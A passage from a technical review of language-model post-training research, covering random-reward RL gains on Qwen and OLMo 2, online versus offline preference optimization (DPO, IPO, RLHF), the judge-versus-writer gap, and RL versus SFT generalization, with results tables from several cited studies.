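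The low-baseline and memorized-test explanations are compatible. Qwen may have scored well without the template partly because it remembered the problems, and almost any training may have taught it to do the same with the template. Neither explanation requires the model to have become better at mathematics.

### Random rewards on fresh problems

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputed that clipping or contamination causes the gains from random rewards. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and reported that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. In their account, the strength of the model matters because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

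Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far on these rival accounts in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used OLMo 2, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They tested it on newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K, so memorized answers can't explain any gains. At the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens, this time of midtraining data, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

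The effect varied widely between runs and between checkpoints. That average came from eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints had an average gain of more than ten points. Shao and colleagues could easily have missed such gains when they tested OLMo 2. Mao and colleagues often report the best of many runs, which exaggerates the effect because nobody can identify the best run without the correct answers.

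They also tested Chen and colleagues' account by training two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so the rewards accidentally reinforced the same number of wrong answers in both. The midtraining checkpoint still gained more than the other checkpoint, 13.7 points versus 2.9 with one set of answers and 4.5 versus 0.6 with the second, so the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves.

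In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. The instruction alone was apparently enough to make the model produce text in the form of a solution during training, and some runs happened to reinforce a useful form.

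That form probably came from OLMo 2's midtraining data, which includes GSM8K's training problems. The new test problems had new answers, but the model had seen many worked solutions of the same kind. This would be elicitation in the ordinary sense, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce correct answers more reliably.

The cause of Qwen's gains on MATH-500 is still unsettled. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, also concludes that the cause is unsettled, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The claim that random rewards help only when a model has memorized the answers does not hold for at least some OLMo 2 checkpoints.

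### Conclusions that rested on Qwen

By mid-2025, researchers doing open work on reinforcement learning usually used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they tested many methods on little else. Shao and colleagues reran two of these methods on other models. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, and the other trains it on a single example. Both worked on Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed on the other models. A higher MATH-500 score for Qwen is therefore no longer good evidence that a new reward teaches reasoning.

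Some of the evidence for elicitation has the same weakness. Shao and colleagues first presented their result as evidence that reinforcement learning brings out hidden abilities. It supports that idea for random rewards on Qwen, but correct rewards may do something more. When they trained Qwen with correct rewards, its use of code rose and then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved, which didn't happen with random rewards. The finding that starting with "Alright" recovers a third of the gain from training also comes from a single Qwen model, and Wu and colleagues found signs of memorized mathematics problems in the Qwen3 series too. Yue and colleagues' crossover has stronger support because they included a Llama model and tested programming as well as mathematics.

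Researchers can train a second copy of a model with random rewards as a control. The difference between the two copies' scores measures how much the correctness of the reward contributed. It was 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, and 75 points on the new word problems for OLMo 2 at the end of its main pretraining stage.

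## Whether preference optimization needs the model's own samples

In RLHF the language model keeps writing new responses while it trains, which takes a lot of compute. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed skipping that step and training on a fixed set of comparisons. On sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method (DPO) did at least as well as RLHF. Open-model developers adopted it quickly. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites its use in the chat model Zephyr and by the company Mistral AI.

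Other researchers held that a model has to learn from its own current outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states their reason as fact, saying that the model soon produces text unlike the stored preference pairs, so "the loss is optimizing on an irrelevant distribution". By April 2024, published results supported both views. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe practitioners as unsure whether they needed either reinforcement learning or preference data from the model being trained.

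### Why fixed pairs might be enough

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible result of RLHF multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π* is that best possible model, and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt x, which nobody can compute in practice. But a standard model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, puts the chance that a rater prefers response w to response l at σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l)). Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

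−log σ( β log[π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)] )

Each term inside σ acts as a reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability has changed since training began. With a smaller β, the probabilities must therefore change more to produce the same difference in reward. The function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a predicted chance that a rater would choose w, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that chance is low.

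At the start, both ratios are 1, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response w and halving that of the rejected response l lowers the loss to 0.626. Halving the probability of w and dividing that of l by 100 lowers the loss further, to 0.517, even though the model is now less likely to write the preferred response.

The formula doesn't depend on who wrote w and l. If the comparisons covered every possible response, minimizing the loss would produce the same model as RLHF, and new samples would be unnecessary. But a real dataset has only a handful of responses per prompt, and training on them only indirectly affects the other responses the model might write.

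Rafailov and colleagues' outline of DPO begins by sampling both responses from the starting model. Because people would rather reuse public datasets, the paper also suggests a workaround for when the model that generated the data isn't available, which is to fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses first so that its output is closer to the data. DPO as first described therefore uses the model's own samples, though these become less representative of its output as training changes it. Training on another model's responses departs further from on-policy training.

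### One loss and two sources of responses

In most reinforcement learning, a program that acts more also learns more about the true reward. Tang and colleagues point out that RLHF is different because the model that scores new responses was fitted to the same comparisons DPO would use. New samples bring no new human judgments, so it isn't obvious that they should help.

To replace the human raters, Tang and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on people's comparisons from four datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. They then relabeled every pair with this model and from then on treated its labels as correct.

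In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter language model trained directly on the relabeled pairs. In the online runs, a preference model of the same size first trained on those pairs. The language model then wrote two new responses to each prompt, the preference model picked the winner, and the language model trained on the resulting pair. Both used the IPO loss, a close relative of DPO's. If z is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, IPO uses (z − 1/2)² instead of −log σ(z), which pushes the two responses toward a fixed margin.

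The score was the share of 2,048 prompts on which the judge preferred a model's response to that of a fixed reference model. In both kinds of run, this score rose and then fell as training went on, because the models began to exploit errors in what they were optimizing. Comparing the two methods after the same number of steps could measure one before its peak and the other after it, so Tang and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

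Online training generally scored higher at equal divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks, with the larger gaps on summarization and helpfulness. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the offline runs' lower scores, since they covered several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting. But the runs differed in labeling as well as sampling, because the small preference model labeled the online pairs and the large judge labeled the offline ones.

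### The same pairs in a different order

Coverage was the first of the five explanations Tang and colleagues had listed. An online run produces many more responses than a fixed dataset contains, and those responses may be more varied because the model changes during the run. To test this, they saved every pair of responses from an online run, along with the preference model's label for each pair.

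A new model that trains on the saved pairs in their original order should repeat the online run exactly, because it starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. Tang and colleagues found that the two runs did nearly match, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. They then shuffled the pairs, so the new model might see batches 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the order 2, 1, 5, 4, 3. The responses, labels and loss stayed the same, but the pairs no longer matched the model's current state.

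On most tasks, the shuffled data did little better than the ordinary fixed dataset. Variety therefore can't explain the gap on those tasks, and neither can the preference model's labels, since the shuffled runs used the same ones. Performance dropped only when the data was heavily shuffled, so the samples don't have to come from exactly the current weights.

On the Chatbot Arena data, by contrast, training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result, which suggests that on this task, which responses the model saw mattered more than when it saw them. Tang and colleagues reply that nobody could have the shuffled pairs without first doing the online run. That is a good reason for a developer not to rely on the method, but it doesn't show that timing is what matters in general.

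### Quality, accuracy, loss and size

Tang and colleagues also tested the explanation that the fixed responses weren't good enough. They had a fully trained online model write both responses in every pair and the large judge label them. A fresh copy of the starting model, trained offline on these much better responses, barely improved. In theory, it should have become better than the model that wrote the data. But the theory assumes that the data cover all possible responses, and these pairs covered only a narrow range of responses that the starting model seldom produced.

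Training worked better on pairs with one response from the starting model and one from a partly trained model than on pairs from two later models. The original dataset was also hard to improve on. The starting model had been fine-tuned on both responses from every pair in that dataset, so its own responses already resembled them. The offline runs had therefore begun with nearly on-policy data, and the online advantage came mostly from updating the data as the model changed.

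The next explanation concerned how accurately models tell good responses from bad. A model trained with one of these losses can also rank responses, since a positive z means that it ranks w above l. Separate preference models were more accurate than language models of the same size. But among the offline runs, models that ranked pairs more accurately didn't write noticeably better responses. Offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the dataset correctly and online models slightly under half, yet the online models wrote better responses.

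Part of the reason may be that preferred responses became less likely during training, most of all in the offline runs. As in the example with β = 0.1, a model can rank a pair correctly by making the good response unlikely and the bad one even less likely. That helps with ranking, but the model becomes more likely to write other responses, and the fixed pairs don't show what those are.

Tang and colleagues also tried a loss with no rejected response, which fine-tunes the model on the better response of each pair. Online training still did better than offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where they were about even. But with this loss, shuffled data did about as well as online data, and coverage, which had failed as an explanation under IPO, fitted the results quite well. Timing may therefore matter partly because some losses push one response down.

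Tang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with larger language models, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, which might not need fresh samples. As model size increased, the gap between online training and training on the ordinary fixed dataset shrank only slowly. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank much faster, so coverage may explain more of online training's advantage in large models than in small ones.

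### When the starting model rarely writes good answers

Tajwar and colleagues had proposed that fresh samples should matter most when the starting model is unlikely to produce the best responses, and little when it already produces them often. This could reconcile the conflicting results.

They tested this with rewards based only on length. One reward favored the shortest possible response, which the starting model rarely wrote. Another favored responses near the average length in the data, which it wrote often. They kept the size of each update fixed and varied how many responses the model wrote in each round of sampling, from 64 to 256. Sampling in smaller, more frequent batches clearly helped with the first reward and made no significant difference with the second.

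The advantage grew when they also skewed the preference data toward lengths the starting model seldom produced. It also appeared in a more realistic test, where a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned from a reward model of human preferences. Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that raters usually favor much longer responses, so ordinary preference training is probably more like the first length test than the second. Their condition might explain the Chatbot Arena result, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure how often their starting model wrote good answers on each task.

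Reusing samples did less harm than training on samples from an outdated version of the model. With PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, eight updates on the same responses worked about as well as one. Unlike plain imitation of the best responses, PPO limits the effect of responses that no longer match the current model.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., also 2024) compared the two methods directly. According to Tang and colleagues, the study focused on implementing PPO better and also found on-policy sampling important. It is weaker evidence about the role of the samples because PPO and DPO differ in many other ways.

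### How fresh the samples must be

Lanchantin and colleagues more cleanly separated the effect of using fresh samples from the effect of using the model's own samples. All their training pairs came from the model being trained, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They varied only how often the copy that generated the responses received the latest weights: never, at intervals of several updates, or after every update. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat responses.

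| How often the writing copy received new weights | MATH-500, correct | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |

Training on the model's own outdated samples helped, and fresh samples added about five points in mathematics and far more in chat. In mathematics, samples up to a hundred updates old worked as well as new ones. In chat, training with samples that old was too unstable, and on Arena-Hard even refreshing the samples every ten updates gave worse results than refreshing them every update. Some of the chat gain may be an artifact, because the reward model gives higher scores to long responses and the responses grew longer, although AlpacaEval's win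 rate corrects for length. The study used only one starting model.

Intermediate schedules like these are common. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), a theoretical study, observes that many methods called online collect their data in batches, and that some mix in responses from other sources. Methods called offline can also use the model's own samples. *OffSeeker* (2026), whose subtitle says that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need" for research agents, trains on about 21,000 fixed pairs, but the model's own fine-tuned version produced both sides of each pair. Its method is therefore evidence for using a model's own stale samples, not another model's samples.

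### Two rounds in every order

None of this explains why some models learn so much from other models' text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, gave three models two rounds of DPO and tried every order of own and outside data. The outside responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For the other rounds, the model wrote its own responses with its current weights. The same preference model, PairRM, labeled both kinds. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

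| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT version) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Outside | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Outside, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then outside | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which Meta had already post-trained, always gained more from its own responses. Phi-2 always did better with outside data, though by small margins. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from outside data as from its own responses, but after that round its own responses helped four times as much as additional outside data.

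Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. A model first needs varied responses to learn what raters like, and later needs good responses to refine its behavior. A model that writes only poor answers can't learn much from the better of two. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues note that outside text can give a model examples of behavior it wouldn't yet reliably produce.

The idea of "stages" needs independent evidence, or it merely restates the results. Sun and colleagues therefore trained Zephyr on a third dataset, written by Llama 3, whose responses were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, it raised the win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round of UltraFeedback, the Llama responses added 8.6 points and more UltraFeedback added 3.0. Zephyr wrote neither dataset, so the change in which dataset helped more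 can't depend only on whether the model wrote the data itself. Zephyr's own responses did best in that second round, adding 12.5 points. Without the correction for length, however, Zephyr's and Llama's responses both led to win rates of about 37%.

The researchers also offer a rule for choosing the data in advance. PairRM compares the model's current responses with the outside responses to the same prompts, and the model then trains on whichever set wins more often. The rule chose the better data in eight of the nine cases in the table. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, where the rule chose another such round but outside data helped more. On two further models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, the rule correctly chose outside data every time. But no version of either model reached a length-corrected win rate of 10%, and most of the differences were under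 two points.

The pattern was broadly similar with a second loss, SLiC-HF, apart from one large failure. After a round of training on outside data, Llama 3 was trained on its own responses, in line with the rule, and its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%. Sun and colleagues call this a collapse and suspect the loss, because the same model did not collapse with DPO.

### Tests in 2026

In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested this in seven European languages. They trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs chosen from 64 of its own responses to each prompt, then repeated the procedure with responses from Aya, a 3-billion-parameter model. On tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning, EuroLLM scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher in five languages when trained on its own responses than when trained on Aya's. It scored 0.6 points lower in Danish and 1.2 points lower in Italian.

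They conclude that the gains "require on-policy data" and that the difference comes from the source of the responses, not their quality. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Aya is a third of EuroLLM's size, so its responses may have been worse. Danish also improved more with Aya's responses than with EuroLLM's. A fairer test would replace Aya with a model that writes about as well as EuroLLM.

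Zhang and colleagues also tried refreshing the samples during training, in Danish only. The score stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's, while training on a fixed set of the model's own samples raised it by about 0.6. Lanchantin and colleagues found the reverse. Zhang's group suggests that constant retraining against one reward model amplified that model's errors, but the runs with refreshed samples also had only 16 responses per prompt to choose from, and the group calls the result suggestive.

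Preference optimization can work without the model's own samples. Outside data more than doubled Zephyr's win rate, and DPO improved Olmo 3 with pairs written entirely by two Qwen models. Fresh samples from the model itself usually work better across several model families and losses, but this advantage can shrink or reverse when the model still writes poorly or when good answers are already common. The reason for the advantage is unsettled, since timing explained most of the gap under one loss and coverage explained it under another. The largest model in these comparisons had 11 billion parameters, and there are signs that coverage matters more as models grow, so the same explanation may not hold for much larger ones.

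## Why learning to judge may be easier than learning to write

Most people can pick the better of two poems more easily than they can write one, which has become a popular explanation of why RLHF works. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used it in his 2023 talk *State of GPT*, with haikus about paperclips as the example. In a 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, he called it the "generator-discriminator gap" and one of his favorite reasons why RLHF helps. The idea predates ChatGPT. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, lists it as an assumption that would let people train agents to do tasks they can't do themselves.

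### Two claims in one remark

Karpathy's version is about human labelers. If they are better at choosing between answers than at writing them, a developer gets more from their time by collecting comparisons than demonstrations. This is plausible wherever people judge well, but the crowd workers who approved of ChatGPT's weak imitators judged poorly.

People may find it easier to judge answers than to write them, but this can't explain why RLHF often beats DPO, because both methods learn from the same comparisons. Explaining that would require a separate claim, that a network needs fewer examples to learn to judge answers than to learn to write good ones. People who find judging easy may still produce comparisons from which a network learns very little. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference in difficulty between writing and judging, both for people and for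 networks.

### Why a reward model shouldn't help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied the claim about networks, starting from a puzzle. In RLHF, the language model learns what raters like only through the reward model. By a basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source. If Z is what the raters like, D the comparisons, r the reward model and π the trained language model, then

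I(Z; π) ≤ I(Z; r) ≤ I(Z; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Sampling new responses doesn't help, since, as Tang and colleagues noted, it brings no new human judgments. RLHF can therefore only lose information about the raters, and DPO skips the step that might lose it.

They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes end in the same place. Any language model π can serve as a judge if one treats the log probability of a response as its reward:

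r_π(x,y) = log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Direct training chooses, from the set Π of all models the network can represent, the one that best predicts the comparisons. It maximizes the sum, over all pairs of a preferred response w and a rejected response l, of

log σ( log π(w|x) − log π(l|x) )

RLHF first chooses the reward function r̂ that maximizes the sum of log σ( r(x,w) − r(x,l) ). It then looks for the model with the highest average reward plus entropy, which is the one whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r̂). If the reward model can represent exactly the functions r_π for π in Π, and both methods optimize perfectly, then

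π_RLHF = π_direct

The proof relies on the fact that both methods begin by maximizing the same quantity over the same set of functions. The best reward function is therefore the log probability under the best direct model, and exponentiating it gives that model back. Suppose there are only two possible summaries and raters prefer the first 80% of the time. Direct training gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The reward model gives them rewards of log 0.8 and log 0.2, which reinforcement learning turns back into probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

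A second theorem extends the result to DPO and to RLHF with a KL penalty, if the network can represent the best possible model. Neither theorem requires the comparisons to cover every response, because both methods use the same set of functions to fill in the missing responses.

### Online training wins anyway

In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, to summarize forum posts. They fine-tuned a model on example summaries, then trained one copy with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. They turned another copy into a reward model by replacing its output layer with one that gives a single score, and trained it on the same comparisons.

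For online training, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for the DPO loss, with the same hyperparameters as before. GPT-4o then compared the finished models' summaries with ones written by people. These are the win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
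| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

One online round starting from the SFT model uses as many updates as one pass of DPO, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. The last row is more surprising because the smaller DPO model gained almost ten points from a reward model trained only on the comparisons DPO had already used.

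This procedure was only loosely "online", because Swamy and colleagues saved compute by sampling all the summaries once, before the updates began. Lanchantin and colleagues did much the same in the runs where they never updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses. Swamy and colleagues' experiment therefore can't show whether drawing fresh samples during training helps. The new pairs also differed from the old ones in where the responses and labels came from, and in how far apart the two responses were, since each new pair contrasted the best and worst of 25.

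### Five other explanations

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers six hypotheses about the gap. One is that the model's own samples are valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues had concluded. Besides the argument from information, Swamy and colleagues object that one could in principle calculate the best model from the reward model without sampling. But the summaries in these experiments could be up to 53 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²⁴⁹ summaries of that length, too many to do the calculation by brute force. Samples may add no information about the raters, but a learner with limited compute may still need them, just as self-taught chess programs need practice games.

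Another hypothesis attributes the gap between online and offline methods to the KL penalty. The penalty's value depends on what the model currently writes, so a method that trains only on stored responses can't control it well unless those responses cover everything the model might write. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap, because adding an explicit penalty to DPO didn't fully close it in earlier studies, and because online methods also do better on tasks where staying close to the starting model matters little. They add that both of their own methods used the same penalty, but this argument is weak because the hypothesis is that the same penalty works less well on stored responses.

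Online training might instead make optimization easier. The loss was the same in both cases, but redundant data can make a solution easier to find, as extra filled squares do in a Sudoku that already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the set of prompts for online training. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. More redundant samples evidently didn't help, though the original set may already have contained enough of them.

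Reward models might also make better use of varied data. The human comparisons involved summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with a narrower set, in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. If variety caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk. An online round after DPO raised the result from 56.8% to 65.2%, a gain of 8.4 points, compared with 9.6 before. This experiment didn't include a second pass of DPO for comparison, so some of that gain may come from training longer.

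One result from the same experiment fits their account less well. Online training from the SFT model reached 58.8%, only two points above DPO, down from the original gap of more than six points. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both methods now learned from the SFT model's samples and differed mainly in who labeled them. But the smaller gap suggests that much of the original difference was due to the source of the summaries used for training. This is uncertain because GPT-4o also judged the final summaries and may have favored the model trained directly on its labels.

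The last of the five explanations, that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses than language models used as judges, was consistent with the results. Reward models were better even on familiar material. On held-out comparisons, the 1.4B reward model had a validation likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for a language model trained as a judge without a reference model and 0.526 for one trained with DPO. The three ranked in the same order when each picked the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues think this difference itself needs explaining, since all three judges started from the same weights and learned from the same comparisons.

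### Searching only among models that suit a simple judge

The sixth hypothesis explains it by the difficulty of what each network has to learn. A reward model reads a finished summary and might only need to check that it mentions the main event and leaves out the trivia. A language model has to choose the first word with all the possible endings in mind. If r is the reward for a complete response, the score it needs for a partial response is

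Q(x, y₁…yₜ) = log Σ exp( r(x,y) )

where the sum runs over every complete response that begins with y₁…yₜ. The best model chooses each next token with probability proportional to exp(Q). Even if r is simple, Q may not be.

The hypothesis also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. There is considerable evidence for this, but no agreed explanation. If so, the reward model will learn a simple reward function, and reinforcement learning will search for a model that is optimal for it. The two stages together therefore search only among models that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all the models the network can represent.

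Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models, and only ten of them are optimal for some simple reward. Picking one out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information from the comparisons, while picking one out of ten takes about 3.3. If the raters' real preferences are simple, the best model is among the ten, and the narrower search needs about a third as much data. The preference for simple rewards is an assumption built into the method and doesn't come from the raters' comparisons, so this saving doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality.

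Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF gives the same result as direct training restricted to this smaller set of models, if the reinforcement learning stage loses nothing. They know of no other practical way to impose the restriction. The theorem doesn't show that real reward models or real preferences are simple.

For summarization, their evidence comes from models of different sizes. A language model wrote up to 25 summaries of a post, and a reward model picked one. When the writing model had 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion picked about as well as one with 6.9 billion. When the writing model had 1.4 billion, larger reward models brought no visible improvement. A larger writing model did improve the results. This pattern would be expected if judging summaries is simpler than writing them. However, all the reward models were trained on the same human comparisons, and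 disagreements among the raters may have limited their accuracy to the same level regardless of size.

### Closing the gap on purpose

The hypothesis makes a prediction that could have failed. Where judging is as hard as writing, online training should lose its advantage.

Swamy and colleagues first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. These are close to the single-token case, in which there would be no endings to consider, Q would equal r, and a judge could be turned directly into a writer. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs, the labels and the reference summaries. DPO raised the 1.4B model's win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and an online round then raised it to 23.2%. With summaries of ordinary length, the online round had added almost ten points.

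They then made judging harder by replacing the raters with ROUGE-L, a formula that scores a summary by how many of its words appear, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. The models never saw the references for the test posts. To judge perfectly, a model would have to know each reference, and a model that knew the references could copy them out. After DPO the model scored 0.354, and an online round left it at 0.352. A second pass of DPO raised the score to 0.358, so there was still some room to improve.

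The advantage shrank in both cases, as predicted, but other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a stored dataset covers them much better, and an explanation based on coverage would also predict that online training adds little. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to estimate scores without access to the reference summaries. If its estimates were poor, online training would fail under any theory in which it depends on a good reward model. A better test would keep the length and source of the summaries fixed and vary only how complicated the reward is.

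All these results come from one main task and one family of rather small models. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. They expect a larger online advantage on tasks that require more planning, such as long conversations or work by agents, but didn't test any.

### Simple rewards in theory and small judges in practice

The equivalence between RLHF and DPO assumes that the networks can represent what they are meant to learn. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyzed cases where a network can't, assuming unlimited data. If only the language model is too limited, RLHF still finds the best model available, while DPO may not, even with new samples. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better. They checked both predictions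 on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). RLHF did better when they froze half of the language model's layers and used a perfect reward model, and DPO did better when they froze nearly all of the reward model and none of the language model.

If both networks have the same limits, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat them both. This advantage doesn't require any difference in difficulty between judging and writing. The setup is close to Swamy and colleagues' main experiment, in which both networks had nearly the same architecture. But in this version of online DPO, new samples are labeled using the true preferences, whereas Swamy and colleagues had only a learned reward model. Shi and colleagues also interpret the ROUGE-L result differently, as a sign that the language model was too limited for online DPO to help.

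Their result for limited data supports the sixth hypothesis more directly. They constructed a task in which the response has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the errors in the learned reward shrink roughly as

reward model: k log d / n

DPO: d / n

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, the reward model needs about a fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO. DPO loses the benefit of a simple reward because its choice of the first token must also account for the tokens likely to follow, which can make all the features matter. The proof covers only this small task, and the faster rate requires a fitting method that exploits how few features matter. But when Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, reward models also did better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

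*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, justifies training a separate judge by citing a similar result by Setlur and colleagues about learning from demonstrations. When experts solve the same problem in many different ways, the shortfall from imitating them shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, while the shortfall with a learned judge shrinks as 1/n. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the first by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. The result concerns imitation, so it supports the general idea but doesn't explain why RLHF should beat DPO.

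The most direct challenge comes from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). It confirms that language models used as judges often do worse than reward models trained with the same data, loss and starting weights, but disputes that this is because they must also be able to write. It attributes the difference to how each computes the reward, which makes the language model depend more on the exact tokens in a response. If that is right, the better scores of Swamy and colleagues' reward models are poor evidence that writing is inherently harder to learn than judging.

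Small judges don't work equally well on every task, either. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a writer with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a judge with 32 billion. When the judge instead had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on its own responses, the writer did no better than when the same judge was only prompted. The paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the writer. A small judge was enough for summaries of forum posts, but a small model may find a mathematical answer about as hard to check as to produce.

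## Whether training on a model's own outputs prevents forgetting and improves generalization

In preference optimization, fresh samples from the model being trained (on-policy data) usually worked better than stored text. During 2025, researchers argued that a model that learns from its own outputs also generalizes better, changes fewer of its weights and forgets less of what it could already do. Most of their evidence compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But besides the source of the answers, the two methods differ in how they score answers, whether the model learns from mistakes, and often the size of the updates. Any of these differences might have produced the benefits.

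### A card game with new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four card values to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings each counted as 10. The test prompts gave a new rule, under which they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Two copies of the model started from the same checkpoint and received equal compute. Reinforcement learning raised one copy's success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered the other's to 3.4%.

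The gap was much larger in a navigation task. The model learned to follow a route through city streets using compass directions, but the test required "left" and "right". The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT. The SFT score is so low that the SFT copy probably kept answering with compass directions.

The two copies differed in more than the source of their training text. The SFT copy imitated example solutions, while the reinforcement-learning copy made an attempt, read a checker's comments and tried again. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new card rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one. Chu and colleagues didn't test the effect of the text's source, and they stressed the reward for a correct outcome. They also found that reinforcement learning failed on the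 card game without some SFT first, and that it couldn't restore generalization after too much SFT.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) takes the generalization gap as established and proposes filtering the SFT data to close it in models that handle images and text. If that works, part of the gap comes from the choice of training examples.

### Small updates and rounding

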